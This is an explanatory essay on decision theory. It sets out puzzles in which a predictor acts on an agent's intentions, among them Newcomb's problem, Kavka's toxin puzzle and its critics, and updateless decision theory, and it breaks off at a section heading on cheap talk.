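# Decision puzzles in which a predictor acts on the agent's intentions

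## Intentions, predictors and three kinds of decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. In most textbook problems, the agent's plans do not affect the surroundings. For example, whether it rains does not depend on whether anyone means to carry an umbrella. In a small family of puzzles, however, someone predicts what the agent will do, often from what the agent intends or claims to intend, and then acts on the prediction in a way that changes what the agent can get. In the hardest of these puzzles, intending an outcome prevents it. Philosophers have argued over such puzzles since Robert Nozick published *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

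The two gates case, a constructed example with no source in the literature, is a puzzle of that hard sort. A traveller must leave a walled town by the East gate or the West gate. An unguarded East gate is worth 100 to the traveller, an unguarded West gate is worth 80, and a guarded gate is worth 0. The town's only guard reads the traveller's intention, with 90% accuracy whichever gate the traveller has in mind, and goes to the gate that the reading indicates. The traveller knows all this, but cannot see where the guard is until reaching a gate, when it is too late to try the other.

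| | Guard at East | Guard at West |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by East | 0 | 100 |
| Leave by West | 80 | 0 |

If a coin toss decided where the guard stood, East would be worth 50 on average and West 40, so the traveller could simply go East. But the guard is good at reading intentions, so settling on either gate probably sends the guard there.

### What a predictor can read

A predictor is anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's act and sets some part of the situation according to the forecast. The guard is a predictor who works from intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts and from doing a thing intentionally. A predictor who has to move before the act must work from intention for the future. An intention in this sense is a settled plan that disposes the agent to carry it out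 and rests on the agent's reasons. This is close to Bratman's (1987) view that intentions are parts of larger, partly filled-in plans and feed into further reasoning. An agent can hope to leave by the East gate, or expect to end up there, without intending to.

Instead of the agent's intention, a predictor might act on what the agent says, a forecast of the act itself, or the agent's policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. All four usually indicate the same act, so they are easy to confuse.

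When someone lies about what they plan to do, their words don't match their intentions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver has no way to collect the money afterwards but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. This driver would almost never pick up a hitchhiker who promised to pay but planned to slip away in the city, whereas a driver who went by the words alone would do so every time.

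People fail to act on their intentions when they change their minds, forget or lose their nerve. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of only 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. For health behaviour more widely, *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one’s future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which roughly half of those who intend to change fail to do so. Such studies mostly rely on people's own reports of their intentions, so some of the gap may be between what people report and what they intend. Researchers can also describe intentions as if they were acts. Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, objected that researchers wrote of motivating action on climate change when their online study of nearly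 8,000 people had measured only intentions to act.

A predictor can also forecast an act without reading any intention. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a game-show story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, then predicts her choice from what such students usually do. She need not have formed an intention when the oracle makes the forecast. Predictors in the literature use many kinds of evidence. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, mentions age, sex, education, eye movements, body language and neural activity. Such evidence might bear on a plan, an act or a policy, so a description of the evidence does not by itself settle which of them the predictor is tracking.

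A policy differs from an act in that it also covers situations that never arise. Suppose two people have never received a blackmail letter, and one would pay if a letter came while the other would not. They have acted the same way so far, but a blackmailer who can tell them apart writes only to the one who would pay. The blackmailer is responding to a policy, or something close to it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes Newcomb's predictor in similar terms, as someone who takes the agent's whole decision function as an input. It also compares modelling another person's decision function to judging that person by reputation.

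### Three ways to choose

In all the theories below, an agent ranks options by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adding up the results. The theories differ in which probability the agent uses and in whether the agent ranks single acts or whole policies.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, and let U be the value of an act combined with a state. The evidential value of an act A is

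V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the state given that the agent does A. If doing A would be a sign that some state holds, that state gets more weight.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, and holds fixed the probability of whatever the act cannot influence. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out alongside several rivals, the states are "dependency hypotheses". Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on the agent's present acts. Writing these as K₁, K₂ and so on, the causal value of A is

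C(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ)

The probability is no longer conditional on A. In the two gates case, the only hypotheses to weigh when the traveller starts walking are that the guard is at the East gate and that the guard is at the West gate.

In everyday choices the change of formula makes no difference. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She should study, because studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Studying has an evidential value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, against 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 for not studying. Causal decision theory gives the same answer, even though not studying is better both if she passes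 and if she fails, because she can influence whether she passes and so may not treat the probability of passing as fixed.

EDT and CDT can lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls an act "auspicious" if it is a sign of good things and "efficacious" if it produces them. In a simple case, a reliable predictor has already acted, and the agent's act can be auspicious without being efficacious, or the reverse.

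An agent who follows an updateless theory starts from a different place. Such an agent ranks whole policies by their value before any observation comes in, picks the best, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation actually made. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. In that first version the agent looked for the best output for the particular input it had received, and Dai later revised the theory so that the agent optimises the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule as a formula. For each policy f, compute

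EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent assigns in advance to history E if its policy is f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score. On receiving an input X, it returns f*(X), with no need to calculate again.

In Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, a predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has come up heads, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, so an agent who follows EDT or CDT refuses. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows the coin came up heads. As LessWrong's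 *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, followers of EDT and CDT would also have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. They differ from the updateless agent in what they do after seeing the coin.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick published the standard test case and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The predictor has now gone, and the agent knows all of this but not what is in the opaque box.

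| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For a follower of EDT the choice is itself evidence about the forecast. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full; given two-boxing, it is 1% likely to be full. So

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

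and the evidential decision theorist takes one box.

For a follower of CDT the contents of the opaque box are beyond the act's influence, so their probability must be the same in both calculations. Call the probability of a full box p. Then

C(one box) = p × $1,000,000

C(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes. EDT and CDT disagree here only because of the predictor. Huttegger (2023) observes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that if nothing linked the contents of the box to the choice, both theories would favour taking both boxes.

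The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With accuracy R, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which holds for any R above 0.5005. Nozick thought that near-certainty was crucial, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. Neal doubts that everyone would, and EDT recommends taking only one box at that accuracy.

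The accuracy figure has to apply to the agent in their present state, including everything they now know. Neal makes this an explicit condition of the problem and uses the game-show story to show how it can fail. The philosophy student knows that the oracle asked only about her studies, and she can guess that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, and a follower of EDT in her position would take both boxes too.

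Neither side has persuaded the other in more than fifty years. One-boxers argue that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers ask us to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they will advise taking both. As the textbook chapter presents this view, the rich one-boxers did not choose well, because they had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a predictable act, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent is free to be someone who predictably takes one box. The two sides disagree about whether to judge how well an agent chooses by its success across such problems, or to judge each choice by the options available at that moment.

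An updateless agent one-boxes here. Before the predictor acts, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and a policy of two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same values, since in the standard problem the agent observes nothing that could make choosing a policy differ from choosing an act. Updateless agents and EDT agents choose differently when both boxes are transparent. In that variant, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Agents who follow EDT or CDT take both boxes when they see that the large one is full. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, because with a 99% accurate predictor the policy of leaving it (and of taking both boxes if the large one is empty) was worth $990,010 in advance, against $11,000 for always taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same choice using their own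 proposal, functional decision theory, whose followers ask which output of their decision procedure would be best. In the version they prefer, followers choose among policies, so it is an updateless theory.

### Why the order of events matters

All of this depends on the predictor acting after it gets the evidence and before the agent acts. If the predictor instead waited to see what the agent did before deciding whether to fill the opaque box, taking one box would cause the million to be there. There would be no puzzle, because CDT and EDT would both favour one-boxing.

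Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes an agent who does not know whether the predictor has already moved or will move after seeing the choice. A second forecaster, also with an excellent record, announces that the agent will either take both boxes, with the predictor moving afterwards, or take one box, with the predictor having moved beforehand. An agent who takes both boxes then has reason to think that taking one would have produced the million. An agent who takes one box has reason to think that the contents were already fixed and that taking both would have added $1,000. For someone who reasons causally, each choice is therefore evidence that the other would have been better, although the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's original problem.

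Moving the agent's deliberation to before the prediction has a similar effect. Neal insists that the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast. An agent who can still influence the forecast has a causal reason to become a one-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a follower of CDT would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal decision theorists can accept this by holding that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box when the time comes.

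Sjölander makes the same point with a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem. The diagram has an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory, but none from the act, which comes after the prediction. The agent's theory can influence the prediction because a predictor who can observe body language or neural activity may detect traces of that theory. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should want a whole population to follow. Causal decision theorists end up richer only if following their theory instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is one in a thousand, so even a slight ability to detect how people reason puts evidential decision theorists ahead.

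In the two gates case, the traveller forms an intention, the guard reads it and takes up a post, and the traveller then walks. Only the intention comes early enough to affect where the guard stands. In Newcomb's problem, the agent need not have any plan when the predictor makes its prediction. In the textbook chapter's version, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before, when the agent has never heard of the boxes. Predictable one-boxers also do well in Newcomb's problem, whereas the guard works against the traveller by going to whichever gate the traveller intends to use. The traveller must decide both what to intend and which way to walk, and a reason relevant to the intention may be irrelevant to the walk. The toxin puzzle isolates this difference, because a billionaire pays the agent for intending to drink something nasty, whether or not the agent drinks it.

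## The toxin puzzle: being paid to intend

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. The agent has a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay them $1 million if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and the agent has no doubt that it works. If the agent has the intention, the money will be in the bank by 10 a.m., hours before the time for drinking, and they are free to keep it even if they then decide not to drink the toxin.

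The million is harder to win than it looks, because an agent who plans to take the money and leave the toxin alone does not intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow also fails, because someone who already plans to change their mind doesn't have the intention. At most, Kavka writes, they intend to intend. The obstacle is that drinking gains the agent nothing, since the payment depends only on the intention. Fear of the toxin isn't the obstacle, since the agent would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars.

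The agent's son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests creating a separate reason to drink. The agent could promise someone who would never release them from the promise, or arrange that if they don't drink, all their money goes to their least favourite political party or a hitman kills them. Any of these would make the intention easy to form, but the contract forbids them, along with hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. The agent then remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won the million when, and only when, they drank. There is none, because either nobody has had the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, the agent grits their teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over. Kavka leaves the end of the story open.

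### Kavka's argument and its two morals

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. What the agent does tomorrow afternoon cannot affect whether the million is in the bank.
2. So tomorrow afternoon the agent will have no good reason to drink.
3. The agent will have a substantial reason not to drink, because the toxin causes a day of pain.
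4. The agent knows all this at midnight.
5. Nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So the agent cannot intend at midnight to drink the toxin.
7. So the agent cannot win the million.

Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons to act, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If an intention were a command people gave themselves, the agent could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. Intentions depend on reasons for action in much the way that beliefs depend on evidence, and a large prize for believing that the moon is made of cheese would not enable anyone to believe it.

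The other moral is that reasons to intend and reasons to act can conflict. The agent has a million dollars' worth of reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. People usually judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act is rational, and here the two standards disagree. Kavka thinks that the act, the intention, or some other part of the agent's thinking must then fail to be rational. For example, the agent might lose the correct belief that drinking isn't needed to win. Kavka had made similar points in 1978 about nuclear deterrence, which involves a conditional intention to retaliate if attacked, and the toxin puzzle extends them to unconditional intentions.

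### Can anyone form the intention?

Step 1 holds unless causes can work backwards in time, and step 7 follows from step 6 if the scanner never makes a mistake. Steps 2 to 6 are more open to challenge. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) tries to describe an agent who could win the money.

One of Mele's characters, Fred, slips the toxin into the tea he will drink tomorrow and arranges to forget doing so. At midnight Fred can intend to drink the toxin unknowingly with his tea, even though he sees no reason to drink toxin. So not all intentions rest on reasons for the intended act. The billionaire still doesn't pay Fred, because the contract forbids forgetting. The money is therefore hard to win partly because of the contract's terms, and not only because of the nature of intention.

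Fred's brother Ted keeps to the contract. An evil genius is determined that Ted should drink any non-lethal toxin near him, and will trick or force him into it if necessary, so Ted is sure he will drink the toxin whatever he intends. He can control only whether he drinks it intentionally, and he minds drinking it equally either way. People can pick between two equally good options, sometimes by tossing a coin, and Ted picks intentional drinking because of the million dollars. He has no reason to abandon the intention after the money arrives, since doing so would not save him from the illness. Mele concludes that Ted wins, even though he knows he has no reason to drink.

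Mele and Kavka give different reasons why ordinary people fail. In Mele's view, people cannot intend to do what they are convinced they will not even try to do. Most of us know that we will have no reason to drink, so, unlike Ted, we are convinced that we will not try.

Ted's case counts against Kavka's general account of intention, but it may not refute step 5, which applies only to people who have a substantial reason not to act. Mele discusses a view on which nobody has a reason to do what they know they cannot do. Ted knows that he cannot avoid the toxin, so if that view is right, he has no reason not to drink and is not a counterexample to step 5. Either way, his method does not help anyone who is able to avoid drinking.

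Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, argues that it is irrational to intend an act if you are in a position to know that the act will be irrational when the time comes. This principle leaves aside whether such an intention is possible. Beddor mentions two explanations for it. An intention may be a commitment to act on the reasons one will have at the time, or it may require believing that there is at least some chance of acting. To test the principle, Beddor changes the offer so that the billionaire pays for drinking the toxin, but first erases the agent's memory of the deal. Tomorrow the agent will find a vial on the doorstep and know only that the contents cause illness. Beddor judges that the agent cannot rationally intend today to drink it, even though drinking would make them rich, because every reason they will be aware of tomorrow will count against it. Rudy-Hiller (2019) points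 out in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about which constraint on intention the puzzle reveals.

Kavka's conclusion is harder to accept when the sacrifice is smaller. In a variant from Fumagalli's *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (2021), the billionaire pays the million if the agent intends to give back one dollar after receiving it, instead of intending to drink a toxin. Giving back the dollar achieves nothing, so by Kavka's reasoning the agent could not rationally intend to do it, which Fumagalli finds absurd.

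It may seem absurd only because most people would be glad to return a dollar, out of gratitude or a wish to keep their word to themselves. Those are reasons to act, and Kavka's argument applies only when there are none. Fumagalli answers that we can raise the sum to be returned until it outweighs any such feelings, while keeping it far below a million. That meets the objection, but the agent would then prefer, all things considered, to keep the money, and it is less obvious that they could sincerely intend to return it. Fumagalli holds that people differ in how well they can control their intentions. Those who can form the intention may do so rationally, and how many can is an empirical question.

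### Does a rational plan make drinking rational?

Other philosophers reject step 2. They accept that drinking has no good effects, but argue that the agent can still have a good reason to drink. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, begins with an example of two farmers, you and me. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would each do better by harvesting together than alone. But I am about to retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you would be work with no benefit to me. You can see this, so you don't help me, and we both harvest alone. If I were someone who returned help when I had sincerely said I would, we would both do better.

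Gauthier concludes that an agent should compare only those courses of action they can choose as a whole. In the toxin puzzle, intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day of illness. Not intending and not drinking brings neither. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, and this can happen, but nobody can plan it. The best course the agent can choose therefore includes drinking. Gauthier holds that the reasons for forming the intention are also reasons for carrying it out, so the rational agent drinks. He adds that a commitment is rational only if the agent expects to be better off keeping it than if they had never made it.

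To make drinking the toxin seem less strange, Gauthier imagines a couch with straps and a tube that will release the toxin into the agent's mouth at eight in the morning. If being strapped down before midnight were the only way to convince the billionaire, the million would surely be worth a bad night and a day's illness. Making up one's mind to drink is a less unpleasant way to get the same money. A critic can agree that it would be rational to make up one's mind, if one could, and still say that drinking is irrational. Gauthier replies that this view makes an agent's rationality an obstacle to the agent's own aims, and that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

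Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He defended "resolute" choice, in which an agent picks the best course at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what they will want to do at each later stage and plans only what they expect to carry out. Kavka's agent is sophisticated and gets no money, whereas a resolute agent drinks the toxin, becomes ill and gets the million dollars.

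Levy agrees that it is rational to intend to drink, and that intending and drinking is better than doing neither. But he thinks a rational course of action can include an irrational step. Gauthier judges the whole course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative. If we judge the drinking the same way, it is worse than not drinking, because it causes a day of illness. Levy argues that Gauthier gives no good reason to judge the part only by the whole. People who stick to good plans may do better overall even if some of their actions along the way are irrational.

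Gauthier argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves the agent's aims, taking into account the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to. An act is then rational if rational deliberation supports it. Unlike someone who deliberates in the ordinary way, someone who deliberates in Gauthier's way can form the intention and win the million. This is a good reason to become such a person. Levy can accept that and still deny that every act such a person performs is rational.

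Parfit (2001) tests this kind of view with an example. Suppose I became disposed to ignore threats, and would have died some time ago if I hadn't. Now someone threatens to blow me up unless I hand over a coconut. On Gauthier's view, as Parfit understands it, I should keep the coconut and be blown up, because the disposition has already done me more good than it will now do me harm. Gauthier does allow people to change their minds if their circumstances differ significantly from what they expected. This exception would cover someone who never foresaw such a threat, but not someone who foresaw it and took on the disposition anyway.

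Michael Bratman thinks that plans are very important, but he agrees with Kavka that the agent should not drink the toxin. He argues that when the time comes to drink, the agent controls only what happens from then on, and should choose between the options that remain. He also objects that an intention alone cannot create a reason to act. If it could, people could justify any act by first intending to do it. Gauthier's defenders can reply that the reason to drink comes from the million dollars that made the intention worth forming, so a pointless intention would create no reason. In his 1987 book, Bratman held that the million was a reason for the agent to cause themselves to intend to drink, but not a reason to intend to drink.

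Bratman still has to explain why people should ever stick to their plans when they would choose differently if they thought again. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives part of his answer, which is that people with limited time benefit from a habit of not reconsidering. He restricts this defence to avoid "rule-worship", or following a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. His later essay, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, turns to regret. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman finds resolute choice too rigid, because it can prevent people from responding to a new ranking of their options, and sophisticated choice too flexible, because it cannot explain why people should sometimes hold out against a new ranking. Bratman proposes asking whether the agent would later regret abandoning the plan. Someone who resolved to stay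 sober before an important evening and then got drunk will probably regret it the next day, while someone who took the million and poured away the toxin will not.

Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen on the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. Whoever is right, the agent's own view of that connection affects whether they can win. An agent who agrees with Bratman expects to refuse the toxin, but one whom Gauthier has convinced expects to drink it tomorrow and regards drinking as rational. Kavka's argument doesn't rule out the second agent's intending to drink, so that agent could win the million even if Gauthier were wrong.

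### Intentions with effects of their own

Most intentions affect the world only by leading to acts, but in the toxin puzzle the intention to drink earns the agent a million dollars whether or not the agent drinks. Kavka called such effects "autonomous". Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, show why these effects are hard to handle in standard models of decision-making.

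A standard decision tree shows the agent's possible acts and any chance events, and gives each path a payoff that depends only on what happened along it. Van Hees and Roy use an example of Bratman's to show the limits of such trees. Terror Bomber bombs a school in order to kill the children inside and terrorise the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions factory next to the school, knowing that the children will die. A court may treat the two differently, but a tree whose only options are "bomb" and "don't bomb" gives both the same payoff.

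Van Hees and Roy deal with this by letting the payoff, ρ(h, p), depend on the agent's plan p as well as on the complete path h. A plan has effects of its own if ρ(h, p) differs from ρ(h, p′) for some other plan p′ that would have led the agent along the same path. To tell the bombers' plans apart, they extend the tree to include the possibility that the school is empty, in which case Strategic Bomber would still bomb but Terror Bomber would not.

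This is not enough for the toxin puzzle, because the agents in the model already have their intentions when the story begins. Kavka's agent has to decide whether to form one. Van Hees and Roy therefore add forming an intention to the tree as a move, which gives three possible endings:

| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| Don't form the intention | No money, no illness |
| Form the intention, then drink | $1 million and illness |
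| Form the intention, then don't drink | $1 million and no illness |

Van Hees and Roy then consider two requirements on a rational agent. An agent who plans to form an intention to do something must also plan to do it, and an agent must not adopt a plan when a better one is available. In the toxin puzzle, no agent can meet both. The best path is to form the intention and then not drink, but the first requirement rules it out as a plan. Forming the intention and then drinking meets the first requirement but is not the best path. They prove that the problem is general. Whenever an agent can form an intention to do something and later choose between doing it and doing something else, some assignment of payoffs makes it impossible to satisfy both requirements together with van Hees and Roy's basic conditions on plans.

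Their tree treats forming an intention as something the agent can simply do, which Kavka denies. An agent who can't help noticing that they will refuse the toxin cannot take the branch marked "form the intention". The consistency requirement partly makes up for this by excluding the plans such an agent could not adopt.

The two gates case can be put in the same form, because the traveller's intention influences where the guard goes. If the guard is right 90% of the time, intending to use the West gate and then leaving by the East gate is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, and intending East but leaving West is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. Intending and using the same gate is worth only 10 for East and 8 for West. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who intends to drink and then does so still gets the million dollars and loses only a day's health, whereas a traveller who follows through on an intention gets at most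 10 instead of 90. The traveller's intention also creates the reason for abandoning it, because the guard has probably gone to the intended gate, while the reason not to drink the toxin exists whatever the agent intends.

### A comparison with Newcomb's problem

In both the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, someone decides whether to provide $1 million based on evidence about the agent, before the agent acts. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, points out that in both cases a person can also have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. In Newcomb's problem, this applies to an agent who hears about the boxes before the prediction.

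A calculation shows how far the similarity goes. Suppose that the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, and change two details of Kavka's story. The agent doesn't see the bank balance until after deciding whether to drink, and the scanner's readings match what people later do 99% of the time, both for those who drink and for those who don't.

| | Million paid | Million not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
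| Don't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

For a follower of EDT, drinking is strong evidence that the money is in the bank:

V(drink) = 0.99 × $990,000 + 0.01 × (−$10,000) = $980,000

V(don't drink) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

So an evidential decision theorist drinks. A standard causal decision theorist does not, because drinking costs $10,000 whether or not the money is in the bank. Wolfgang Spohn, however, has defended drinking on causal grounds, using a theory that includes the agent's own decision process. As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor need only be a little better than chance, since EDT favours drinking if the readings match people's acts more than 50.5% of the time.

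Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, obtains equivalent formulas for intending. With a prize M, an illness as bad as losing T and a scanner of accuracy P, intending to drink is worth PM − T and not intending is worth M − PM. With the figures above, these come to $980,000 and $10,000. The formulas assume that everyone who intends to drink does so. Wapner thinks the model fails as advice because following it would require rational people to form an intention they cannot form.

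Once the agent has seen the bank balance, the evidential argument for drinking disappears. Drinking now leaves the agent $10,000 worse off whether or not the million is there. Followers of EDT and CDT therefore both refuse, just as they take both boxes when Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An updateless agent that expected the scanner to track its policy would still drink.

In Kavka's original story, the agent knows from the bank balance by 10 a.m. whether the money has arrived, which by itself blocks the evidential argument. Kavka also gives the agent no reason to believe the 99% figure. The scanner detects intentions, and people who have been paid are free to change their minds, so even a perfect scanner might predict poorly who will drink. The nephew's enquiries turn up no helpful record. If past winners drank less often than past losers, and the agent expects to be like them, drinking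 would be evidence that the agent had not won the money, as well as being unpleasant.

The evidential argument works only if the agent is unsure what they intended or what the scanner found. Hiding the balance would not be enough to restore it, because an agent who remembers what they intended at midnight, and knows that the scanner is perfect, can work out whether they have been paid. They then learn nothing new from drinking, just as the philosophy student in Neal's game-show story learns nothing about the opaque box from her own choice.

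Whether a follower of EDT can form the intention also depends on whether they expect to see the balance. If they expect not to know whether the money has arrived, they can predict that drinking will seem the better choice tomorrow, so they can intend to drink and will probably be paid. If they expect to see the balance, they can predict that they will refuse to drink, and Kavka's argument applies to them as it does to a follower of CDT. Before midnight, they would therefore do well to arrange not to find out the balance, although this is close to the deliberate forgetting that the contract forbids.

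### Repeating the offer

Pittard's *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle* describes a version of the case in which the agent has to drink toxin many times. This version arises from the theological question of whether a rational God could stick to a policy of not preventing the harm that people do. In Pittard's story, a billionaire tosses a coin. If it lands heads, an agent called Verity gets no money, but she may drink a toxin that causes a minute of nausea. If it lands tails, there is no toxin, and the billionaire gives her $1 million if and only if she would have drunk it on heads.

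If the offer comes only once, Verity has nothing to gain from drinking after the coin lands heads. The case then has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, and followers of EDT and CDT both refuse. Now suppose she knows the billionaire will repeat the offer a large but indefinite number of times. She is perfectly rational, so she can expect to make the same choice every time the coin lands heads. If she follows EDT, she will treat drinking now as a sign that she would drink in future and will therefore win whenever the coin lands tails. With ten tosses still to come, she can expect about $5 million if she drinks and nothing if she refuses.

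A follower of CDT has reason to drink only if drinking has good effects. Pittard suggests that it might, because a rational person who decides to do something after careful thought also endorses doing it in similar situations, and this endorsement may cause them to act the same way later. But under standard CDT, what matters is the difference an act makes. If drinking is rational, Verity will drink on later tosses anyway, because she will be rational then too. Refusing once would not change this, so there seems to be no point in her drinking now.

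Pittard thinks this reasoning is mistaken, and uses another case to show why. Gavin and Hilda are in separate rooms, each with a button that gives whoever presses it a mild electric shock. If at least one of them presses, they both receive $1 million. Each is certain the other is perfectly rational. It seems obvious that Gavin should press. But if pressing is rational, Gavin can be certain that Hilda will press, so his own shock would achieve nothing. If not pressing is rational, Hilda will not press, so Gavin should press. CDT therefore gives him no stable answer. Pittard concludes that it can be rational to help bring about a good result even when one is certain it would happen anyway. If so, Verity can rationally drink for the sake of her future winnings.

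The trouble for CDT depends heavily on agents being certain of their own rationality and that of others. If Gavin thinks there is even a 1% chance that Hilda will not press, pressing is worth an extra $10,000 to him in expectation, and a causal decision theorist will accept a mild shock for that. Similarly, suppose Verity thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that refusing now would lead her to refuse next time. Drinking is then worth 0.5 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $500 from the next toss alone, and most people would accept a minute of nausea for that.

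Even in Pittard's version, Verity has to avoid making exceptions. After the fourteenth toss lands heads, she might decide to drink every toxin except the fourteenth, which would spare her a minute of nausea without affecting later tosses. Pittard replies that Verity could reason the same way on every toss. Her real policy would then be to skip whichever toxin was in front of her, and she would never win anything.

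This reply does not work if one toss is different from the rest. If Verity knows that a particular toss is the last, drinking on heads can no longer help her in future. The same problem arises if the billionaire announces that on one toss only, the toxin will be red and cause two minutes of nausea. Verity can refuse the red toxin and still be someone who always drinks the ordinary green one, so refusing does not reduce her winnings on later tosses. But then she would not drink the red toxin if the coin landed heads, so if it lands tails on that toss, the billionaire does not pay.

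## Saying what you intend to someone who acts on it

Kavka's billionaire could scan the agent's brain for an intention. Most people who want to know someone's plans have to rely on what that person says, and anyone can say "I will drink the toxin" without intending to. Declaring an intention is itself an act, and its effects depend on how the listener responds. So the speaker has to decide what to say as well as what to do, and the listener has to decide whether to believe it.

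Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think a sensible listener can still have reason to pay attention to it. Talk doesn't directly affect what anyone gets, but it can change what the listener does, and a speaker whose interests match the listener's will lose by misleading them.

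### Two tests of a declaration

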